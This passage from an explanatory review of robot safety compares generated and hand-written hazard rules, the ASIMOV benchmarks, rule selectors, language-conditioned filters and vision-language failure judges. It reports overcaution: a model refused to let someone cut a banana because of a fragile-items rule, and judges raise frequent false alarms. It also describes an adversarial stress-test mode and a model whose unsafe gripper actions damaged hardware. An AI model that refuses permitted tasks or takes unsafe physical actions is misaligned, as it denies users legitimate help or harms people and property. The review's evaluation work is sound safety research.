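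The main argument for such a floor is that comfort is a poor guide to physical danger. Jafari's volunteers were fairly comfortable with a robot moving at 2.8 m/s, a speed from which the corridor robot would need almost 2 m to stop. In the experiment by Gao, Zhu and Zhuang, stretching the robot's arms forward moved its hands 45 cm closer to the participants, but they stopped it only 31 to 36 cm farther away, so its hands came 9 to 14 cm nearer to them than its torso did with the arms down. Gao and colleagues therefore want physical safety to remain a separate hard constraint.

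Learned boundaries also contain errors that no user chose. In a simulated test with 1,600 correctly labelled states, SECURE's barrier classified 4.1% of unsafe states as safe. When the data contained many more safe examples than dangerous ones, the barrier became too permissive. A user who shows the robot only a few bad positions could produce this imbalance. The person whose preference sets the boundary may also not be the one at risk, since an operator in a hurry may choose a setting that endangers bystanders.

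The case against a minimum distance is strongest in personal care. A robot that has to stay 0.3 m away can't hand anyone a glass or help them eat, and the people who most need that help may be willing to accept a small risk of being bumped. In a crowd, a minimum distance can leave the robot with no way forward, which Marpally and colleagues mention as a known problem. An engineer can also set the distance wrongly, for example by basing it on the standard walking speed in a place where children run.

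These objections apply more to a large fixed distance than to having a minimum clearance at all. At 0.3 m/s the corridor robot stops in about 2 cm, so a minimum that depends on speed lets it come close when it moves slowly. For a handover, an engineer could replace the clearance with limits on speed and contact force. The running child is a reason to raise the minimum, and a personal setting can also increase the clearance wherever the robot recognises the person in front of it. Mistaking an adult for a child delays the robot by a few seconds, but if it mistakes a child for an adult, it may keep only the minimum clearance, so the engineer has to set that minimum to suit children wherever they might be present.

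## Hazards described in words

A minimum clearance can keep a robot from hitting a patient, but it doesn't help when the danger comes from what the robot does with an object. A robot that puts a soft toy on a hot stove may start a fire without coming near anyone. Whether an action is safe also depends on the setting. A robot may need to pick up a chainsaw to demolish a wooden structure, but it shouldn't pick one up while clearing a dinner table.

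Roboticists handle such hazards in four ways. People can write rules in ordinary language, or a model can generate them from data. If the list of rules is long, a trained selector can pick the ones that apply to the task. Or the robot can query a vision-language model about whether an action is dangerous, without giving it any rules. The first three methods usually need a vision-language model too, to determine whether a rule such as "avoid fragile items" covers a banana.

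### How a model writes rules from pictures

Sermanet, Majumdar and colleagues (2025), in *Generating Robot Constitutions & Benchmarks for Semantic Safety*, generated rules and test questions together. A vision-language model suggested a dangerous addition to each of a set of video frames of ordinary homes and offices, such as a small child or a chainsaw, and an image generator added it to the frame. The vision-language model then wrote several contexts for each edited image. For each context, it wrote instructions that would have good, neutral or bad results, and rules to prevent the bad results. A chainsaw on a table led to the rule "I shall never point a running chainsaw at any living being".

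The test, called ASIMOV, also includes questions based on injury reports from about 100 American hospitals. In one question, a school custodian in a hurry has just mopped a hallway, and the model has to judge an instruction to leave without putting up a warning sign. The robot rules the researchers tested came only from the pictures, not from the injury reports.

To reduce thousands of rules to a usable set, the researchers sometimes picked rules at random or had a language model summarise them. The best method was to go through the list and add a rule only if the set didn't already cover it and it caused no ethical conflict.

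A language model then amended the rules. It invented a situation in which following a rule would be wrong, added wording to handle it, and repeated this until it found no more such situations or reached a set number of passes. For example, science-fiction writer Isaac Asimov's First Law of Robotics forbids a robot to injure a human. A robot surgeon that took this literally would refuse to perform a life-saving operation, so the amendment tells it to minimise harm. Amended rules become more general and much longer. Five passes expanded one set of 32 rules from about 3,000 characters to 34,000.

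### Agreement with human labels

Sermanet and colleagues tested 339 rule sets with Google's Gemini 1.5 Pro. A rule set scored well if the model's answers matched people's votes on whether the test instructions were undesirable. In normal mode, the model classified each instruction by whether it violated the rules. In "adversary" mode, the prompt also told it to treat good as bad and bad as good, but still to obey the rules. This mode tests how much the rules guide a model whose own values are unreliable.

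| Rule set | Normal | Adversary | Average |
|---|---|---|---|
| No rules | 83.6% | 33.6% | 58.6% |
| Asimov's Three Laws | 85.1% | 65.1% | 75.1% |
| Nine principles from the AI company Anthropic | 86.4% | 69.8% | 78.1% |
| 32 generated rules | 79.1% | 58.4% | 68.7% |
| The same 32 rules after five amendments | 86.7% | 74.6% | 80.6% |
| 128 generated rules after ten amendments | 87.7% | 80.9% | 84.3% |

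The paper's headline figures are the best average, 84.3%, and the rise from 68.7% to 80.6% through amendment. Both depend heavily on adversary mode. In normal mode, the best generated set of rules beat the Three Laws by only 2.6 points and having no rules by 4.1 points. The comparison with no rules is also uneven, because without rules the model had to answer the vaguer question of whether the instruction was undesirable.

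Some very short rule sets did about as well in normal mode. "Do no harm" scored 86.3%, and a two-line set called "Good Person", written by a researcher and amended once by a model, scored 88.8%. Three words can't contain much knowledge of household hazards, so most of the agreement must come from the model that interprets them. The longer sets do better when that model is compromised.

Amending the rules does not always help. Ten passes of amendment lowered the Three Laws' score from 85.1% to 81.5% in normal mode, but the 32 generated rules did worse than no rules until the model amended them.

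The test has 1,140 human labels, so each score has a margin of error of about 2 points either way. Picking the best of 339 rule sets on the same questions also inflates the winner's score, just as picking the best of 100 gain settings does. The normal-mode results are therefore weak evidence that generated rules are better than hand-written ones.

### Questions and rules from one process

Sermanet and colleagues kept the test's images, contexts, instructions and rules separate from those used to generate the rule sets, so a rule can't match a test question simply because both came from the same image. But the same model, prompted in the same way, generated the hazards for both the rules and the questions. If it never produces the example of a lamp cord caught around a glass jug, that hazard will be missing from both. The main test therefore measures performance on new examples from the same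 distribution.

The injury questions are a somewhat harder test, because the rules came from pictures and the questions from hospital reports. Gemini 1.5 Pro scored 94.7% with six generated rules, 89.7% with no rules and 87.6% with the Three Laws. OpenAI's GPT-4 Turbo scored 93.2%, 90.6% and 92.0% respectively, so the generated rules beat the Three Laws by only about a point. The questions have just 163 human labels. Those labels are independent of Gemini, but Gemini also wrote the questions, so people could label only the situations it had generated.

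The researchers also used seven driving situations from another team's study of attacks on robots. One amended set of 24 generated rules led to the right verdict in all seven. A model with no rules also got all seven right once it was prompted to reason step by step and warned about tricks. Seven correct answers are still compatible with an error rate of about 35%.

The best set of rules generated from science-fiction plots averaged 83.6%, only 0.7 points below the best set generated from home and office pictures. This small difference suggests that much of the benefit comes from long, general guidance and not from knowledge of particular rooms. However, ASIMOV includes some science-fiction dilemmas, which may have helped the science-fiction rules.

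The hand-written rules in the comparison were also weak. Asimov wrote his laws for stories, and Anthropic's principles are not a list of kitchen hazards. A fairer test would give a safety engineer the same pictures and a fixed number of hours to write rules, then ask questions about homes that neither the engineer nor the model had seen.

Even a perfect score on ASIMOV would not show how often a robot violates its constraints, because the model only judges instructions. In a live video demonstration, the model refused to let someone cut a banana because a rule protected fragile items. On a robot, that mistake would do little harm, but wrongly allowing an action could injure someone. *When the World Is the Test Suite* (2026) describes a test in which a leading model directly controlled a robot's gripper. The testers stopped the real-robot trials after unsafe actions damaged the hardware.

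### Later versions of the test

*Can AI Perceive Physical Danger and Intervene?* (Jindal, Kalashnikov and colleagues, 2025) introduced ASIMOV-2.0. One model generates the scenarios, and an optional second model gives feedback on them until they are clear and close to the original report. Five people label each text scenario and each video, and the researchers discard cases where the labellers disagree too much. Discarding these cases makes the labels more reliable but removes some of the hazards that people find hardest to judge.

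The new version tests models rather than comparing rule sets. GPT-5, Gemini 2.5 Pro and Claude Opus 4.1 identified the likely injury in a written scenario 92.3% of the time on average. The best models scored lower, about 74%, when judging how an action would change the risk. They also recognised fewer dangers in videos than in text, with gaps of 27 points for Claude Opus 4.1 and 40 points for GPT-5.

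Another part gives the model a physical limit, such as a maximum load of 20 kg, and has it point to objects a robot could safely handle. The models pointed to at least one forbidden object in 38.6% to 75% of cases. Limits on the gripper's shape and type caused the most errors. A sentence about a robot's body is easy to reuse for a new robot, but the model may still misapply it.

Jindal and colleagues used videos of accidents and asked for the last moment at which a humanoid robot could have prevented the injury. This is the point of no return, judged by eye instead of calculated from the robot's dynamics. Gemini 2.5 Pro's estimates were off by 0.75 seconds on average. A corridor robot moving at 2 m/s travels 1.5 m in that time, which is more than its stopping distance.

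Giving the models more time to reason generally reduced violations, especially for small models. Jindal's team also trained a Google robotics model on 200 examples, after which it broke fewer constraints than any other model. The same process produced the training and test examples, so the result is weak evidence of how the model would handle other kinds of hazard. *Gemini Robotics* (2025) reports that Google trained earlier models in that family on ASIMOV-type questions, so the same caution applies to them.

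*Gemini Robotics 2 brings whole body intelligence to robots* (Parada, July 2026) announced ASIMOV-Agentic, which tests a model that directs a robot by calling other software. Google DeepMind's *Evals* page lists four abilities: refusing tasks that break operating limits, triggering a stop when a person comes too close or hardware fails, withholding tasks the robot probably can't do, and asking for help when an instruction is unclear. *Introducing Gemini Robotics ER 2* (Hansen and Xu, 2026) reports that Google's newest reasoning model for robots beats its predecessor and other leading models at following safety instructions and detecting people nearby. The model also halted a humanoid when a person approached and restarted it when the area was clear. Other developers are also moving from testing with questions to testing actions. For example, the benchmark *Look Before You Jump In* (2026)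 covers household hazards in a closed loop, where each action changes what the model sees next.

### Choosing which rule applies

A robot with a long rule list may do better if it reads only the rules that matter for its current task. *A Generalizable Approach to Safety-Aware Robotic Behavior Planning*, by Wu, Liu and colleagues, trains a small network to choose among the 93 rules in its library. A vision-language model first describes the scene in words. An existing language encoder turns the description and task into one list of numbers, and each rule into another. From the task and scene, the network calculates a dividing plane, with direction $w$ and offset $b$, and then measures which side of it each rule falls on:

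$$d_i = \frac{x_i^{\top} w + b}{\lVert w \rVert}$$

Here $x_i$ is the network's representation of rule $i$. The robot applies the rule if $d_i$ is positive. This lets a rule about liquids apply when a robot carries water past a laptop but not past a sink, even though the two tasks are worded similarly.

The researchers trained the network on 50 tabletop scenes and tested it on 50 new ones with three tasks each, or 150 queries in all. For comparison, they ranked the rules by how closely each rule's text matched the query and took the same number from the top.

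| Method | Applicable rules found | Selected rules that applied | Exactly right set |
|---|---|---|---|
| Text similarity | 24.3% | 26.1% | 0% |
| Learned selection | 37.5% | 40.2% | 2.7% |

Learned selection was better on every measure, but it still missed more than 60% of the applicable rules. If eight rules applied to a task, it would typically find three and add four or five that didn't apply. It chose exactly the right set for only four of the 150 queries.

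Wu and colleagues did not test a hand-coded rule selector. An engineer could tag each rule with the objects it concerns, such as liquids and electronics, and apply the rule whenever those objects appear together. A simpler baseline would give the planner all 93 rules. Their planner used GPT-5.5, which could easily process a list that long, though the extra rules might make it too cautious.

A second model, the inspector, checks each plan before the robot moves. If the plan looks unsafe, the inspector writes a corrected set of rules and the planner tries again. After three failures, the robot asks a person for help. The researchers fine-tuned three versions of the inspector and tested them on 390 cases from 30 unseen scenes. The three versions gave the right pass-or-fail verdict in 90.0% to 97.7% of cases and recovered about 98% of the missing rules. Their full corrections were exactly right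 in only 35% to 67% of the failures they caught. The inspector seems far better than the selector at identifying which rules apply, although the two tests measured this differently. The verdict scores also count false alarms and missed dangerous plans together.

The system can learn after deployment. When the inspector corrects a plan and a reviewing model approves the correction, the system retrains the selector and inspector and adds any new rules to the library. In the researchers' test, the system started with no training on the 50 original scenes. They gave it the scenes in five groups of ten and tested it on each group before letting it learn from that group.

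| Scenes already learned from | Applicable rules found | Selected rules that applied | Final plans safe and complete |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0% | 0% | 30% |
| 10 | 20.5% | 53.3% | 40% |
| 20 | 46.2% | 40.0% | 20% |
| 30 | 43.6% | 48.6% | 20% |
| 40 | 23.1% | 60.0% | 50% |

The last column comes from human review. Each group has only ten scenes, so the rise from 30% to 50% means two more acceptable plans, which could easily be chance. Wu's team attribute the uneven results to differences in difficulty between groups. They could check this by testing the system on one fixed set of scenes after every update. The library is also worth checking by hand, because the reviewer that approves new rules is a language model, and a bad rule could affect every later task.

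### A filter that takes instructions

Choosing the right rule affects a robot's plan, but a safety filter has to check every movement. Tabbara and colleagues gave their language-conditioned filter a sentence such as "avoid the wine bottle", camera images and the robot's joint positions. A pretrained robot model combines these inputs, and a learned score estimates whether the proposed action will lead to failure. If the score is too low, the filter looks for a safer action close to the proposed one.

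The sentence does not define the hazard from scratch. In the two collision tasks, the researchers trained the filter with a hand-written distance function:

$$h(s,c) = d_{\min}(s,c) - d_{\text{thresh}}$$

Here $d_{\min}$ is the smallest distance between the arm, including anything it holds, and the objects named in sentence $c$. The sentence specifies the objects, the engineer sets the threshold, and the filter learns the unsafe set during training. The filter does not learn why a bottle might be dangerous or what would happen if it spilled.

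In a simulated task, an arm had to move a block while avoiding one or two named objects. The shared filter reduced collisions from 76% of runs to 46%, but task success fell from 100% to 40%. Separate filters for each object had more collisions (56%) and more successes (54%) than the shared filter. In a wiping task, the separate filters had fewer collisions (58% of runs against 72%), but both approaches left nearly all the dirt behind.

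The researchers then put two objects in each scene and named only one in the constraint. They steered the arm towards the named object in one run and towards the other in the next. A useful filter should block the first contact and allow the second.

| Task | Objects | Hit the named object | Touched the other object |
|---|---|---|---|
| Moving a block | Familiar | 26% | 74% |
| Moving a block | New | 52% | 60% |
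| Wiping | Familiar | 38% | 56% |
| Wiping | New | 56% | 70% |

With new objects in the block task, collisions with the named object doubled. The gap between the columns shrank from 48 points to 8, so the filter also lost most of its ability to tell the two objects apart. If each figure comes from 50 scenes, as in the main comparison, the rise in collisions is unlikely to be due to chance, but the remaining 8-point gap could be.

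New colours caused less trouble when the task was to stack three blocks in order. The filter guided the arm to the right blocks in 80% of runs with familiar colours and 82% with new ones, but in 72% when some blocks were also a new shape. With four blocks, new colours alone lowered the rate from 64% to 44%. A test that varied only colour in the three-block task would therefore have overstated how well the filter generalises.

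In *Safe Reinforcement Learning with Natural Language Constraints*, Yang, Hu and colleagues trained simulated agents in 2021 to obey sentences such as "Make sure you don't walk on water after walking on grass". They reserved 20% of the sentences for testing and changed the rewards and maps. Agents trained with their method broke fewer constraints than those trained with the alternatives. Because the new sentences expressed the same kinds of constraint as the training ones, the test shows that an agent can cope with new wording but doesn't show whether it can understand a new type of hazard.

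### No-go areas added by speech

An operator may notice a hazard only after the robot arrives. *Updating Robot Safety Representations Online from Natural Language Feedback* (Santos, Li and colleagues, 2025) describes a system that accepts commands such as "Avoid the area surrounded by caution tape". A pretrained detector finds the described thing in the camera image and draws a box around it. The system uses a depth sensor to project the box onto the floor and adds that area to the failure set. It then recomputes the unsafe set using a model of the robot's motion.

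When a spoken command adds a no-go area, the system updates its previous value function, because recomputing it from scratch would take too long while the robot is moving. The update changes fewer values, since the new area affects only part of the floor. Spoken commands can add to the failure set but never remove anything from it, so a careless operator can't make the robot ignore a wall.

This division of work makes it easier to switch to a new robot. The detector doesn't depend on the brakes, and an engineer can replace the motion model without collecting new demonstrations. By contrast, the filter by Tabbara and colleagues learns the robot's motion together with the meaning of the sentence, so it would probably need retraining for a different arm.

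Santos and colleagues tested the system in simulated homes and on a real robot. One home had an exercise area and another an expensive rug, neither of which an ordinary obstacle map can distinguish from open floor. To see whether wording mattered, they described the same place in several ways, such as "free weights area" and "exercise station". They scored the detected area $\hat F$ against the true one $F^\ast$ by their overlap:

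$$\text{IoU} = \frac{|\hat F \cap F^\ast|}{|\hat F \cup F^\ast|}$$

This measure can give a cautious box the same score as a dangerous one. If the rug covers 6 m², a 10 m² box that contains the whole rug scores 0.6. A box of the rug's own size and shape that misses a quarter of it also scores 0.6, but the robot could then drive over the exposed part. Testers should therefore also report how much of the true area the box leaves out.

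Even a perfect safety filter will protect the wrong place if the robot has the wrong no-go area. *Building Trustworthy Household Robots through Open-World Safety* (Tsai, Lyu and colleagues, 2026) discusses 30 trials of CORE, a system that infers no-go areas from camera images without being told about them. The remaining failures came from misreading the scene or misplacing the boundary, not from failing to enforce a correct one. Tsai's team also give an example that no floor area would capture. A robot lifts a desk lamp whose cord is caught around the handle of a glass pitcher, and pulls the pitcher off the table without touching it.

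### Vision-language models as judges

A distance function can't easily detect a spill or an unstable stack, so developers want a vision-language model to decide whether a failure has occurred. Tabbara's team tested eleven models on 500 simulated images, half of which showed a failure. Each question named one or more objects the robot had to leave undisturbed.

| Model | Failures caught | Safe images wrongly flagged |
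|---|---|---|
| Gemini Robotics-ER 1.6 | 56.4% | 4.8% |
| GPT-5.5 | 52.8% | 8.8% |
| RoboBrain2.0-32B | 85.6% | 64.4% |
| Qwen3-VL-32B | 33.2% | 5.2% |
| Cosmos v3 Super | 0% | 0% |

Gemini Robotics-ER 1.6 had the best overall accuracy, 75.8%, but missed almost half of the failures. RoboBrain2.0-32B caught the most failures, but only by flagging most of the safe images too. Cosmos v3 Super labeled every image safe, and four other models either caught fewer than one failure in ten or labeled nearly every image safe.

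Failures are rare in ordinary use, so even a low rate of false alarms can make most alarms wrong. If one image in 100 showed a failure, Gemini would catch about 56 of the 100 failures in 10,000 images and raise about 475 false alarms, so roughly nine out of ten alarms would be wrong. A robot that stopped at each alarm would get little done, and its operators might start to ignore the alarms.

Part of the problem may be missing information. The researchers counted any disturbance from an object's starting position as a failure, but a single image may not show that a box has moved 5 cm. Google's newer Gemini Robotics ER 2 judges success and failure from video and is designed to catch spills and slips as they happen. Hansen and Xu report that it does this more accurately than ER 1.6, so current models may do better than 56%. They measured whether a task succeeded, though, and a robot can complete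 its task after knocking over the bottle it was told to avoid.

Even a better judge would recognise only the failure set, not the unsafe set. Its labels could help train a filter that acts earlier, but the filter would also learn the judge's errors.

### Who writes a rule and who interprets it

The rule about the running chainsaw is learned, because a model derived it from a picture, but anyone can read, question or delete it as they could a hand-written rule. "Do no harm" is hand-written, but what counts as harm depends on a learned model. For rules in words, it is therefore worth asking separately where the sentence came from and what determines its meaning.

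| Constraint | Source of the rule | What decides when it applies |
|---|---|---|
| "Brake at 1 m" | An engineer | A distance measurement |
| Motorway rules learned by a decision tree | Driving data | A comparison of numbers |
| "Do no harm" | A person | A vision-language model |
| The chainsaw rule | A model and a picture | A vision-language model |
| A spoken no-go area | An operator | A learned detector and a motion model |

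A fair comparison of hand-written and generated rules would use the same model to interpret both. Most of the comparisons by Sermanet and colleagues do this, and the differences in normal mode are small. Changing the model can make a larger difference. On the injury questions, the identically worded Three Laws scored 87.6% with Gemini 1.5 Pro and 92.0% with GPT-4 Turbo. A hospital that updates its robot's model should therefore test its written rules again, even if the rules haven't changed.

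Readable rules are easier to correct at a new site. One generated rule barred the robot from touching door handles without adult supervision. This would be a nuisance in an office, where someone could delete it, but a hospital might want to keep it. Once people have edited a generated set of rules, it is partly learned and partly hand-written.

This advantage shrinks as the rules get longer. The set that scored 84.3% has about 298,000 characters, roughly the length of a short novel, and few hospital managers would check it line by line. A set of 32 rules with about 12,500 characters, which someone could read in ten minutes, averaged 82.3%.
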